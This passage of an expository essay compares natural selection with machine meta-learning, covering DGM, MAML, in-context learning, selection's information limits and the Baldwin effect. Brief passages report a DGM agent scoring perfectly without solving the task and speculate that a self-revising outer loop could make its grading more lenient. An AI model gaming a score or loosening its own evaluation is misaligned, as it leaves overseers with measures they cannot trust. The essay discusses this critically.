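With a written goal, a program can work out how much each part of a system contributed to the result, as the wave network's outer loop does for each weight. Zong and colleagues describe methods that divide a shared reward among a team of agents so that each can improve at its own role. When a moth survives, all its genes survive with it, including those that didn't help. A stated goal alone doesn't solve this problem, since the moth breeder has one and still sees only which moths are pale.

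People can also change a written goal on purpose. *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaced DGM's coding score with one that rewarded agents for not inventing the output of tools they had never run, and kept the rest of the method the same except for using fewer test tasks. The moths' surroundings, by contrast, changed as a side effect of industry.

Finally, a written goal allows a test on tasks outside it. DGM's researchers evolved agents on one coding benchmark and tested them on another:

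| Agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Best agent evolved on SWE-bench | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Best agent evolved on Polyglot | 24.5% | 30.7% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, almost as much as the 16.5 points gained by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. But the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so an agent may learn more from SWE-bench. The language models also differed between the two benchmarks, which could account for part of the gap.

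### What a written goal costs

An outer loop can overfit to the tasks its designers chose. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes an outer loop that trains a small language model so that a learning step on a text has much the same effect as including the text in the prompt. The model began to overfit substantially after a single pass through the training data. The simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues showed that evolution, which has no written goal, can overfit too. But a programmer can reduce overfitting by choosing more varied tasks, an option a lineage lacks because it can't choose its environments.

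A written goal also makes it possible to score highly without the intended ability. In one DGM experiment, an agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. According to *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020), evolutionary programs often exploit loopholes in a badly specified fitness function, including bugs in the simulated environment. Natural selection has no equivalent failure because there is no intended ability separate from reproductive success, so losing its gut and eyes does not count as a failure for a parasite that leaves more descendants.

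The risk grows if the outer loop can change its own scoring. In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, the blueprint that the outer loop revises includes the scoring function and the instructions for the grading agent. A new blueprint could score higher by making the grading more lenient, unless people keep a separate test that the loop can't modify. The paper reports no results, so it is unknown whether this would happen in practice. Zong and colleagues describe a more advanced stage, in which a system revises how it evaluates itself along with everything else about how it evolves. Such a system would still have a written goal, but it would have revised the one people wrote.

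### In-context learning

Some machine meta-learning happens without anyone making it the goal. Given the prompt "chien, dog; chat, cat; cheval", a language model will probably continue with "horse", without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) traces its link with meta-learning to Brown and colleagues (2020).

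During its initial training, a language model only learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss for a text is:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum covers every token in the text. This goal is stated, fixed and computable, but it has no term for learning. Still, a model that works out the pattern in the first few lines of a bilingual word list will predict the remaining lines better, so training favours weights that let the model learn as it reads. Because every token counts, a model that works out the pattern by the third line has a lower loss than one that needs thirty, just as Grimmer's chicks survive more often if they learn after fewer mistakes. In-context learning lowers the loss immediately, so it can arise without anything like second-order selection.

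*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) explains how in-context learning differs from methods such as MAML. Researchers specify the inner procedure in those methods, but nobody specifies the one used for in-context learning, which exists only implicitly in the model's weights.

Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, tested whether in-context learning also appears in models trained on other kinds of data. They used 100 rules, each of which turns a string of eight 0s and 1s into another string, for example by reversing it. They translated the strings into the symbols each model was trained on, such as DNA letters or amino acids, then gave the model several examples and a new string. For comparison, they gave it the same strings with the outputs shuffled among the inputs. A model that does better with the correct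 pairs must be using the rule, not just guessing common outputs.

Models of language, genomes, proteins, integer sequences, images and time series all did better with the correct pairs. In all of these except images, the same rules tended to benefit most. The chess model did no better with the correct pairs, and the music model showed only a weak effect after many examples. Predicting the next token therefore doesn't guarantee in-context learning, even when the data are highly structured.

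The outer goal depends on the training data as well as the loss. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that when unusual cases are more common in training, a model identifies new tasks better, but it generalises worse if training data are limited. The people who choose the data therefore set part of the outer goal, often without having in-context learning in mind.

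An implied goal may produce broader learning than a stated one. Breslow and colleagues contrast in-context learning that emerges without being a training goal with models that researchers explicitly train to learn from examples. One explicitly trained model, which had trained on linear and cosine functions, failed when a task combined the two. But they also cite recent robotics work in which explicit training carried over well to new situations, so this pattern may not hold generally.

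Researchers also disagree about whether in-context learning is learning at all. According to *Learning without training* (2025), Reynolds and McDonell argued in 2021 that the examples only help a model retrieve abilities it already has. Other researchers found that simplified models trained on in-context learning tasks adjust their predictions in a way that resembles gradient descent. Breslow and colleagues' results are some evidence against pure retrieval, since a genome model is unlikely to have trained on their tasks. But genomes contain repeated and reversed sequences, so some of the simpler rules may have been familiar. If retrieval is the main explanation, in-context learning resembles the genetic triggers in Parter, Kashtan and Alon's circuits, which switched quickly between tasks their ancestors had already done.

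### Stated goals in biology and unstated ones in computers

Breeding and laboratory selection both give evolution a stated goal. Barnett, Meister and Rainey wrote down exactly when a lineage of *Pseudomonas* counted as extinct, kept the rule the same from vial to vial in the main experiment, and could check it by looking at a plate. All three answers are the same as for the wave network, although the bacteria's mutations were as undirected as any in nature. A stated goal therefore distinguishes designed selection from undesigned selection, whether in machines or in living things.

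Programmers have also tried to do without a stated goal. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer world of programs that copied themselves. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) quotes his argument that organisms must be free to "invent their own fitness functions", because a simulation with a fixed one is a dead end. The paper adds that self-copying isn't enough and that the system must also allow new kinds of interaction to evolve.

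In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) removed the fitness function from a simulated population. Organisms survived if they met limits on energy and resources and compared well with others on several internal measures. In 7 of 12 runs, evolution stayed active, meaning that enough genetic changes lasted for more than 500 generations, but the organisms' complexity levelled off in all seven. In a later experiment, Sharma let the organisms change their surroundings by releasing a chemical, and this didn't increase complexity either.

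This is a small study by one researcher, and 12 runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Genesis also kept some written targets. One mechanism adjusted the limits so that 70% to 90% of the population remained viable, and another brought back old genotypes when novelty fell too low. Without either mechanism, more than 90% of runs failed. Sharma plans next to let whole simulated worlds reproduce according to how much complexity they sustain, which would reintroduce a written objective at the level of worlds.

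### Researchers as an outer loop

Most of the machine systems described so far are products of a larger outer loop, in which researchers choose architectures, training methods and data. Researchers also chose DiscoRL's written objective. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes how the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, built on decades of earlier inventions, including recurrent networks and attention mechanisms. Researchers kept each of these inventions for their own reasons at the time.

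This loop has no single written objective. A laboratory may adopt an architecture because it scores well, because it runs efficiently on chips the laboratory already owns, because customers will pay for it or because a rival is using it. A benchmark puts a number on one of these reasons, but no formula combines them all. The reasons can conflict, and people weigh them differently.

Developers of the coding assistant Aider tested it on the Polyglot benchmark over the course of a year. DGM's agent started below Aider on that benchmark and finished far above it after 80 rounds. This is good evidence that an automated loop can raise a score quickly, but weaker evidence that it can replace human developers. DGM had to improve only the score, while Aider's developers presumably also wanted it to be pleasant to use, cheap to run and easy to maintain.

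The researchers' loop does not reliably select for adaptability either. Inventors usually get credit for what a new method can do now, so a method that would make later inventions easier may lose to one with better results this year. Citations partly correct for this, because they credit a paper for the work that others build on it, much as HGM credits an agent for its descendants. But citations accumulate after other researchers have decided whether to use the method.

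Researchers, unlike natural selection, can notice that a benchmark no longer measures what they care about and replace it. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so anyone who claims that the field is accelerating has to test old and new systems on the same tasks.

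## Comparing the timescales

One outer-loop step takes about 20 years in human evolution and can take about a second in MAML. A comparison also needs the number of inner steps per outer step and the information gained per outer step. A faster chip shortens each outer step without changing the other two quantities, and shorter steps need not make progress accelerate.

### Inner steps per outer step

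Under matching A, a human round is one generation, and the inner steps are the changes that learning makes to a brain. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second, which is probably too low, and a generation lasts 20 years. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the number of inner steps is:

2 × 31.5 million × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

A brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates for every one that genetic evolution makes. It is unclear what should count as one update, but even if this figure is a hundred times too high, the ratio is about 12 million to one. Genes don't pass on what a brain learns, though culture preserves some of it.

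MAML's inner loop is tiny by comparison. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) used MAML to train a network to tell five kinds of object apart in photographs after seeing one or five labelled examples of each. Training took 30,000 outer steps, each covering four tasks with five inner steps per task. The brain in the calculation above would complete the total of 600,000 inner steps in three and a half days.

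Raghu and colleagues then tested how much of this small inner loop the network needed. They distinguished the network's head, its final layer, from its body, the earlier layers that extract features from a photograph. The head has to change for every task, because the same output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. The body might not. When they froze the body of a trained network, so that only the head could adapt to new tasks, accuracy hardly fell:

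| Version | One example of each kind | Five examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, whole network adapts | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| MAML, body frozen after training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| ANIL, body never adapts in the inner loop | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL, no adaptation after training | 48.0% | 62.2% |

ANIL stands for "almost no inner loop". NIL goes further and discards the head after training. It labels a new photograph by comparing its features with those of the labelled examples, so it takes no inner steps. The inner loop still mattered during training, since a network trained without a head reached only 38.3% and 43.0% accuracy.

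In these tests the outer loop had already found features that suited nearly every task, so the inner loop had little left to learn. Human genes, by contrast, build a brain that can learn French or chess, but they don't encode knowledge of either. MAML has the two loops of matching A, but most of its learning happens in the outer loop, whereas most of what an adult human knows comes from the inner one.

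The result may partly reflect how similar the test tasks were to the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a variant of MAML that freezes the head instead, so the body has to change for each task. BOIL did better than both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks came from a different kind of data. An inner loop probably helps more when the tasks are less familiar.

Some agent systems also take very few inner steps per outer step. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fits matching B, because its inner loop searches through successive versions of a skill, the written instructions an AI agent follows to do a task. The outer loop revises a "meta-skill", five files of instructions for improving skills, which cover how to diagnose a failure, which earlier cases to consult, how many new versions to try, what edit to propose and how to apply it. Neither loop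 changes the language model. The outer loop acts once every two inner iterations, and a standard run contains only five iterations and two revisions of the meta-skill.

On OfficeQA, which tests answering questions from documents, the agent scored 31.8% without a skill, 48.9% when only the skill evolved, and 55.3% when the meta-skill evolved too. On SealQA, which involves searching for answers, the scores were 29.2%, 37.2% and 45.3%. Revising the meta-skill probably helped, but it may not account for the whole difference, because the version without those revisions could also make only one new skill at a time and couldn't use ideas from other branches.

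### The information limit on selection

The information each outer step gains about what works limits how much it can improve the inner loop. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

Suppose every pair of parents has four children and only the better half of the children survive. If 10% of the children have a particular genotype, at most 20% of the survivors can have it, even if every carrier survives. Write p for the genotype's share before selection and p′ for its share afterwards:

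p′ ≤ 2p, so log₂(p′/p) ≤ 1

If two parents have four children and two survive, selection gains at most one bit per generation. A genotype's share of the population can then at most double each generation, so a genotype found in one individual out of 1,024 needs at least ten generations to take over. Larger families raise the limit. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that it would be log₂(16/2), or 3 bits, if parents had 16 children and two survived. Selection in nature usually gains less than the limit because accidents that kill regardless of genotype supply no information.

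The same arithmetic applies to lineages. In Barnett, Meister and Rainey's experiment with *Pseudomonas*, 26% of the lineages in one group initially died out at each transition. A surviving lineage's share could therefore rise by at most a factor of 1/0.74, or 0.43 bits. Once the bacteria had evolved their switching mechanism, the extinction rate fell to 10% and the limit to 0.15 bits. As the lineages became more evolvable, each round of selection between them supplied less information.

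Recombination changes the calculation because the doubling argument assumes that offspring are copies of their parents. If each parent has a good version of a different gene, a child can inherit both. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), David MacKay found that recombination can raise the gain from about one bit per generation, with mutation alone, to the order of √G bits, where G is the genome size.

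Recombination produces genomes that differ a lot in quality. Suppose a genome has G genes, each with a good and a bad version, and fitness is the number of good versions. If half the versions in the population are good and recombination has mixed them thoroughly, the number of good versions per genome varies like the number of heads in G coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. For a genome of 10,000 genes, the average rises from 5,000 good versions to 5,040 in one generation. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genes again, so the next generation has new combinations to select from.

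This is a best case, because it assumes that a good version of a gene adds the same amount to fitness whatever the other genes are. Real genes often interact, as *topA* and *spoT* did in Lenski's *E. coli*. When many genes interact, a version that helped a parent may not help its child, and the gain can be far smaller than √G.

Mutation also destroys information, and selection has to replace it. Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses this to argue that the meaningful part of human DNA can't exceed about 100 million bases. If copying alters one base in 100 million each generation, a genome of that size suffers about one new error per generation, roughly what one bit of selection can remove. At two bits per base, the limit is 25 megabytes. But an addendum to the essay reports that the limit didn't hold in a simulated population with sexual reproduction.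 The information the population could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so a mutation rate ten times lower would allow a hundred times as much, not ten. One bit per generation is therefore a reasonable limit for asexual lineages that keep half of their offspring, but a poor guide to what animals can achieve.

### What a score leaves out

An outer loop that receives only one score per run has a similar limit. A score with S possible values carries at most log₂S bits. When an agent such as SICA takes 60 coding tests, the number it passes can have 61 values, so this score carries less than 6 bits. A program that is told which tests the agent passed can gain up to 60 bits from the same run.

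But the limit applies to what the outer loop learns from the score, not to how much the next version can improve. Suppose a language model proposes two edits of a hundred lines each, and a test shows which one works. The test supplies one bit, yet the agent gains a hundred lines of working code. Most of the knowledge in those lines came from the model's training. Similarly, when Parter, Kashtan and Alon's circuits met a new goal with one mutation, they relied on information that earlier selection had stored in the map. The limit matters most when proposals are random and the score is the only feedback.

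Evolution strategies get around the limit by using many runs. For a rule with 10,000 parameters, a single random change has only about a hundredth of its length along the most useful direction. Combining 100 random changes, using the score of each, raises that share to about a tenth (√(100/10,000)). Recovering the whole direction takes about as many runs as there are parameters.

A meta-gradient from a single run can give the whole direction in which to change the weights. For a network of 74,000 weights, it has one number per weight. These numbers aren't all independent, because a gradient can't contain more information than the data it comes from, and five labelled photographs contain limited information. Still, the data and the record of learning usually contain far more information than the final score.

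The drawback is that this takes a lot of computation, because the program has to trace how each inner step affects all the later ones. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) used meta-gradients to tune only two numbers, a network's initial learning rate (the size of its adjustments, α in the wave network's step) and how quickly that rate fell during training. They used 5,000 outer steps, and each meta-gradient required a complete training run. With runs of 20,000 steps, this takes 100 million inner steps.

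The table compares the three quantities for these systems. The calendar times for machines are approximate because they depend on the hardware. Lenski's *E. coli* go through six to seven generations a day, so a contest between lineages that lasts several hundred generations takes months.

| System | Matching | Calendar length of a round | Inner steps per outer step | Information per outer step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
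| *E. coli* lineages in Lenski's flasks | B | Months | Hundreds of generations | At most 1 bit when one of two equally common lineages wins |
| Humans | A | About 20 years | About 1.2 billion brain updates | At most 1 bit if half the children survive, possibly more with recombination |
| MAML on photographs | A | About a second | 5 on each of 4 tasks | A direction for every starting weight |
| Wu and colleagues' learning rates | A | Seconds to minutes | 100 to 20,000 adjustments | A direction for two numbers |
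| MetaSkill-Evolve | B | Minutes to hours | 2 revisions of a skill | Scores and a written record of recent revisions |

### How far ahead the outer loop looks

Long inner loops take a lot of compute, so programmers often measure the result after a few hundred steps and hope that what works then will also work after many thousands. The number of inner steps before the measurement is the horizon (k in Mₖ and Aₖ). Wu and colleagues found that a short horizon can favour a learning rate that is much too low, an effect they call short-horizon bias.

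The network's error is like a valley with steep sides and a long floor that slopes gently toward the lowest point. Each adjustment uses only a sample of the data, so its direction is slightly wrong. A high learning rate makes the network bounce between the sides, which raises the error, but it also moves the network quickly along the floor. A low rate stops the bouncing almost at once.

Suppose the high rate covers 1% of the remaining distance along the floor at each step, and the low rate 0.1%. After 10 steps, 90% of the distance remains with the high rate and 99% with the low one. This difference is small, so the low rate may look better because it causes less bouncing. After 1,000 steps, the high rate has covered almost the entire distance, while 37% remains with the low rate. The program can then reduce the high rate to stop the bouncing.

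Wu and colleagues demonstrated the bias on a simplified problem with 1,000 dimensions. The loss after 250 steps was 63.86 when they chose each learning rate for the next step alone, and 4.25 when they chose the rates for all 250 steps together. They then trained a small network to read handwritten digits, using learning-rate schedules tuned for horizons of 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times higher with the 100-step schedule than with the 20,000-step schedule. The difference in how many digits the networks misread was smaller.

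The bias requires both noisy adjustments and a valley that is much steeper in some directions than in others. On the simplified problem, looking one step ahead worked as well as looking far ahead when there was no noise. Tasks like the wave network's avoid the bias because their inner loop is meant to be short, so the outer loop already measures what programmers want. But a method that works best after five steps may be useless for training a large network, and good results from MAML don't rule this out.

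Early and late success can conflict in a similar way under natural selection. In Lenski's flasks, the *topA* mutation gave the eventual losers an early lead but blocked a better route to higher fitness. Population size and how often the environment changes affect how long a lineage has before its early results decide whether it survives.

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues varied how quickly the environment changed in Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs. The world held up to 22,500 programs of 100 instructions each. Programs that could perform certain logical operations ran faster and so copied themselves sooner. One environment rewarded a set of operations that the other penalised, so no program could do well in both. The two environments alternated about every 3, 30 or 300 generations,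 for about 30,000 generations in total.

To measure evolvability, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common program from each population and generated every possible mutant with one or two mutations, more than three million per program. They then counted how many of these were perfectly suited to the other environment. The median was about 45,800 when the environment had switched every 30 generations, about 4,600 when it had switched every 300, and 1 when it had stayed constant. When the environment had changed every 30 generations to a random set of rewards, the median was only 16, so high evolvability also depended on the changes being predictable.

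*How Evolution Got So Good At Evolving* (Cowing, 2025) reports that evolvability didn't rise when the environment switched too quickly, such as every 3 generations. This is probably because mutations need time to spread. A mutation that doubles its share every generation takes more than 14 generations to go from one program to 22,500, and by then the environment would have switched several times. With 300 generations between switches, a mutation has plenty of time to spread, but for most of that time selection favours programs that stay suited to the current environment.

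These programs had a fixed mutation rate. When Kumawat and colleagues let the rate evolve from the same starting value, it ended up about 125 times higher in the world that switched every 30 generations than in a constant one. They then moved the populations to an environment with 127 new tasks. Descendants from the switching world evolved to perform a median of 42, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor and 18 for those from the fastest-switching world. Among programs with the same fixed mutation rate, the earlier environment made no significant difference. The advantage on new tasks therefore came from the higher mutation rate, not from the evolved map that helped in familiar environments.

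Luis Zaman, one of the researchers, says in Cowing's account that once a population had this evolvability, "it seems like it didn't get erased by future evolution". Parter, Kashtan and Alon's circuits lost theirs within a few tens of generations under a constant goal. The two results may be compatible, because Parter and colleagues penalised large circuits, whereas the Avida programs had a fixed length and gained nothing by losing instructions. The Avida programs also reproduced asexually and couldn't sense their surroundings, unlike an animal that can change its behaviour when conditions change and so depends less on mutations to do so.

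Programmers can choose the time horizon over which they evaluate meta-learning, if they have enough compute. The outer loop in MetaSkill-Evolve judges a meta-skill by how much recent versions of the skill improved on their parents. But the system allows a new version to become a parent only if it scores higher than its own parent. So an edit that lowers the score now but would make better edits possible later is never built on, however good the meta-skill is.

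Wang, Yan and colleagues also varied how often the outer loop acted, keeping the number of meta-skill revisions at three:

| Inner iterations per meta-skill revision | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.9% | 44.1% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 41.4% | 44.1% | 90.4% |
| 8 | 39.8% | 43.2% | 88.5% |

MetaSkill-Evolve concludes that revising the meta-skill frequently works best, because a meta-skill goes out of date as the skill changes. The Avida populations did best at an intermediate rate. The same might be true of MetaSkill-Evolve, since the researchers didn't test a version that revised the meta-skill after every iteration.

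The OfficeQA result is hard to interpret. The best score in this comparison, 48.9%, is the same as the score without any meta-skill revisions. The standard run, with one iteration and one revision fewer, reached 55.3%. If such a small change can move the score by more than six points, chance could account for much of the difference between the rows. Repeating each setting several times would show how much of that difference is due to chance.

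## Comparing what is inherited from learning

In MetaSkill-Evolve, each new version of a skill starts from the text of an earlier one, so it keeps the results of the earlier search. A crow that learns to crack nuts can't pass the technique to its chicks genetically. Under matching A, evolution discards nearly everything an animal learns, while programmers can choose how much of a machine's learning to keep.

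### The barrier between learning and genes

Learning changes the connections between nerve cells in the crow's brain, but not the DNA sequence in the eggs or sperm from which its chicks grow. Cells use DNA to make proteins but can't translate a protein back into DNA, a rule that Francis Crick called the central dogma. As *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (Keesing and Stork, 1990) explains, an animal therefore can't directly write what it learns into its genes, although selection can put similar information there indirectly.

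A channel from the brain to the DNA wouldn't be enough to make learning heritable. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) points out that something would also have to work backwards through learning and development to find which genetic changes would produce the desired brain. The genotype-phenotype map is complicated and partly random, so this is very hard to compute even when the desired result is known. The genome is also too small to record the state of every connection in the brain. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so recording one bit for each would take more than 16,000 genomes.

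The clearest exception is the immunity that bacteria acquire to viruses. When a virus infects a bacterium, the bacterium may cut about 30 letters out of the virus's DNA and insert them into a part of its own genome called CRISPR. The cell uses the inserted piece, called a spacer, to recognise the virus and cut it up, and its descendants inherit both the spacer and the immunity. This avoids both problems, because the cell acquires DNA directly and doesn't have to work backwards from a trait to a gene, and because it has no separate eggs or sperm that the new DNA would have to reach. But spacers only record which pieces of DNA to attack, so a bacterium can't use them to store any other skill.

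Epigenetic marks, chemical tags that affect how much a cell reads a gene without changing its sequence, are a weaker exception. Some plants pass them on for many generations, while mammals erase most of them in eggs, sperm and early embryos. A mark can turn a gene up or down, but a crow would need far more than that to pass on a learned technique this way.

Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) accept that genetics has not ruled it out, but do not consider it a main mechanism of evolution.

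### The Baldwin effect

Learning can still guide evolution without entering the genes. J. M. Baldwin and C. Lloyd Morgan both proposed this idea, now called the Baldwin effect, in 1896. Suppose a new kind of nut becomes the only winter food on an island. Crows that can learn to crack it survive, and those that learn quickly eat more. Over many generations, selection favours crows that need less and less practice, until chicks crack nuts with none. The behaviour has become innate, although no crow passed on what it learned.

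Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation was the first computer model of this. Each of 1,000 individuals had 20 genes, and each gene controlled one possible connection in a small neural network. A gene came in three versions. One set its connection correctly, one set it wrongly, and the third, written "?", left the connection for the individual to set by learning. At the start, a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter were wrong and half were "?". An individual learned by trying random settings for its "?" connections up to 1,000 times, stopping if it found the right ones. A network was of no use unless all 20 connections were right.

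The odds show how much guessing helps. An individual that guesses once gets each connection right either because it inherited the correct allele or because it inherited "?" and guessed correctly:

(1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2)²⁰ = 1/2²⁰, or about 1 in a million

With 1,000 guesses, an individual still fails if it has even one wrong allele, since no guess can change it. The chance of having no wrong alleles is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%. Such an individual has 13 switches on average and may run out of guesses before it finds the right setting. Overall, an individual's chance of success is about 1 in 1,800. So the chance that at least one of the 1,000 individuals succeeds in the first generation is about 43%, compared with 0.1% if each guesses only once.

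Hinton and Nowlan claim that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing and testing a new organism. In their model, 1,000 trials multiply an individual's odds of success by nearly 600, so each trial helps a little more than half as much as a new organism and requires far fewer resources.

Learning also gives selection a slope to climb. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the fitness of an individual that succeeds on trial g:

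fitness = 1 + 19(1 − g/1,000)

An individual that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 connections right has a fitness of 20. The table applies the formula to individuals with no wrong alleles.

| Switches left to learning | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 19.96 |
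| 0 | None needed | 20 |

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, a "?" allele leaves a switch to be guessed through learning. Replacing five of 15 "?" alleles with correct ones raises fitness about sixfold, so selection strongly favours it. Replacing the last one raises fitness by only 0.2%, because guessing a single switch takes about two trials, so "?" alleles remained common. *How to Shift Bias* reports that average fitness reached about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with about 1 expected without learning.

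Fontanari and Santos object that this shows only that selection favours the ability to learn. The Baldwin effect also requires the learned behaviour to become innate, so they ran the simulation until every individual carried the same genes. When each individual had 1,000 learning trials, the fully correct genotype spread to the whole population in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. Without learning, they estimate that this would happen in about 9 runs out of 100 million. The second figure is approximate because they extrapolated it from populations that started with more correct alleles, but the difference is far too large for that to matter.

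The size of the gap depends on the starting conditions. Santos, Fontanari and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) that evolution without learning can also be fast in this model if about half the alleles start out correct. Learning may then even reduce the odds that the correct genotype takes over. Fontanari and Santos found that the correct genotype spreads quickly once it exists, whereas Hinton and Nowlan thought recombination would break it up whenever it appeared.

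Too much learning can hinder a behaviour from becoming innate. In Fontanari and Santos's runs the best number of trials was about 256, because with many more even an individual with several switches does nearly as well as one born with the answer. Similarly, in Keesing and Stork's pattern-recognising neural networks, the genes evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. But when Fontanari and Santos let the number of trials evolve, selection favoured individuals with more trials than was best for the population because, as with mutators, it acted on what helped individuals at the time.

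The Baldwin effect therefore weakens the barrier without removing it, because information still reaches the genes only through selection. Hinton and Nowlan also limit their claim to problems that would be hard for evolution to solve without learning. If intermediate forms are already useful, as biologists usually assume, learning helps much less.

### Keeping or discarding what a network learned

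Programmers can choose whether offspring in simulated evolution inherit what their parents learned. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), by Fernando and colleagues, compared three versions. In the Darwinian version, networks inherited weights and never learned. In the Baldwinian version, networks learned and selection acted on their performance, but their offspring inherited the weights from before learning. In the Lamarckian version, offspring inherited the weights from after learning.

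The researchers first tested the Baldwinian version on fitting waves, a task Finn, Abbeel and Levine had used to test MAML. It did about as well as MAML, although MAML needed less data in simple cases. Evolution had the advantage of needing no gradient through the inner loop, so it could allow any number of learning steps and change things that have no gradient, such as the set of movements available to a robot.

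The other tests used a simulated running robot called a cheetah. In one, it had to match ten target speeds, each slightly higher than the last. The Lamarckian version did best, followed by the Baldwinian and then the Darwinian. Weights that suit one speed are a good starting point for a slightly higher one. In the other test, the robot had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes. The Baldwinian version did best. The Lamarckian version did worst because its robots got stuck running backwards, and weights that suit running backwards are a poor starting point for running forwards.

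Fernando and colleagues conclude that inheriting learned weights helps when tasks are similar and hurts when they are varied or change quickly. The evidence is thin, since the forwards-and-backwards test had only two Baldwinian runs, two Lamarckian runs and one Darwinian run. The robots also differed in how they learned within a lifetime. Baldwinian robots returned to their inherited weights before every episode, whereas Lamarckian robots kept learning on the same weights through all ten episodes. The Lamarckian version may have done worse because of this difference rather than because offspring inherited learned weights.

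In the forwards-and-backwards test, the evolved learning rates rose to high values in the Baldwinian version and fell to the lowest values in the Lamarckian one. A robot that returns to the same starting weights before every task needs to learn fast, while one that keeps its earlier learning may do better by changing little. Passing on what a system has learned can therefore weaken selection for learning well, so current performance may improve while adaptability falls.

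Midler and Vazquez returned to Baldwinian inheritance in an August 2026 preprint in the journal *eLife*. Their networks had to associate items with attributes, for example that a canary can fly. Each network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the best ones produced offspring from the weights they had before training. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 epochs to learn the task, down from 1,597 at the start. Yet before training, the evolved networks were no better at the task than the first generation.

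In the notation for the two loops, A₀ stayed low while Aₖ − A₀ rose. A₀ also stayed low in a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained ones, although their movements resembled those of successful networks. Midler and Vazquez did not report whether these networks learned to balance the pole faster.

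*eLife*'s editors called the study useful but its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer thought the method rediscovered earlier work, including that of Fernando and colleagues. The same reviewer suspected that evolution had simply spread the items apart inside the network, which made them easier to label. Another asked for a comparison with networks that alternated a little training with random noise, to see how much selection contributed. The networks also evolved on the same task they later learned, so the experiment doesn't show that they would learn new tasks faster.

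Evolving the speed-up also took a lot of training. If the population stayed at 100 networks, evolution used 100 × 100 × 4,000 = 40 million epochs to save about 1,450 epochs each time a network learned the task. About 28,000 networks would have to use the result before the epochs saved matched the epochs used to evolve it.

### What machines can pass on

Learning changes a model's weights, which anyone with the file can copy exactly, so developers don't have to rely on selection to preserve what the model has learned. As with a CRISPR spacer, the acquired information is already in the form that the next generation uses. For example, a copy of a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of animal can recognise all of them from the start.

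Copied weights work only in a network with the same arrangement of units. Distillation avoids this limit by training a new model to match an old one's outputs, so the two can have different architectures. Code and written notes can pass between systems that have even less in common.

| What developers pass on | Who can use it | What the next system may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Models with the same architecture | Nothing the old model had learned |
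| Outputs, through distillation | Any model that can train on them | Abilities that the outputs didn't reveal |
| Code, such as a harness | Any system that can run it | The reasons for each edit |
| Logs and memory | Any model that can read them | Whatever nobody recorded |

A model can inherit what another model learned even if the two share no common ancestor. For example, a developer can train one company's model on text that another company's model wrote, if the licence allows it. Bacteria also exchange genes with distant relatives, but this is rare in animals.

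A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it has to relearn grammar, arithmetic and everything else the previous model knew. It inherits the training program, the cleaned data and what researchers learned from earlier failures, but none of the previous model's weights.

The faster training runs grow, the less is wasted by starting each model from scratch, relative to the size of the new run. If each model uses r times as much computing as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/(r − 1) times as much as the new one. With r at 10, that is 11%, so even perfect reuse of all earlier training would save little. With r at 1.5, the earlier models together used twice as much as the new one.

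### What a population of agents should inherit

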